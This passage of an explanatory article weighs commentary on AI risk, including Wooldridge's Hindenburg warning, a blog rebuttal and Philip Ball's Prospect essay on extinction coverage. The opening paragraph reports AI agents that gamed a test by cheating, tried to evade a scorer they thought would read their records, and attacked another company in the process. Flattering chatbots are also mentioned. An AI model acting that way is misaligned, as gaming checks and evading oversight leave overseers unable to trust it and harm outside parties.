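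On the other hand, the agents' mistakes support what he said about truth. The lecture's synopsis in Stagetext's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) says that these systems cannot tell what is true and what isn't. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They went on to attack another company while trying to get round this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built.

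Wooldridge's second claim, that one disaster could finish the technology, has held up less well so far. The technology was not abandoned as the airship was. The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files, not footage of a fireball. There was so much to read that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Airship passengers could also soon switch to aeroplanes, but a company that gives up large language models has no obvious substitute.

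The flyingpenguin blog post *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* objects that AI already does harm all the time, and that Wooldridge was wrong to present the danger as a single future crash. The two studies of agreeable chatbots give this some support, because giving millions of people a little bad advice could do a lot of damage without causing a recognisable disaster.

### Criticism of reporting on AI risk

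Alarm about AI spread in the autumn of 2026. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published by Prospect on 7 October, traces it to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent.

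Ball criticizes the coverage in general, not Sample in particular. He argues that the AI industry promotes the extinction story because the story makes its products look like the work of geniuses and their arrival look inevitable. Journalists then assume that the people who build the technology must know best, he says, and few ask where the claims come from. On the BBC's Newsnight, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only express shock. In Ball's view, even arguing about the percentage concedes too much, because it accepts the industry's framing of the question.

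Wooldridge's warning mostly escapes this criticism. He works at a university, and the ruin he predicted was the industry's own.

Ball is right that reporters should ask what a figure like 10 percent is based on. But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, and some of the people making this one gave up jobs in the industry, including Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball replies that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may be so, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any insider's warning, however good the evidence.

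The better test is whether outsiders can examine the evidence. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand of the agents' records to analyse, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Even so, the researchers spent only six days on site at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published.
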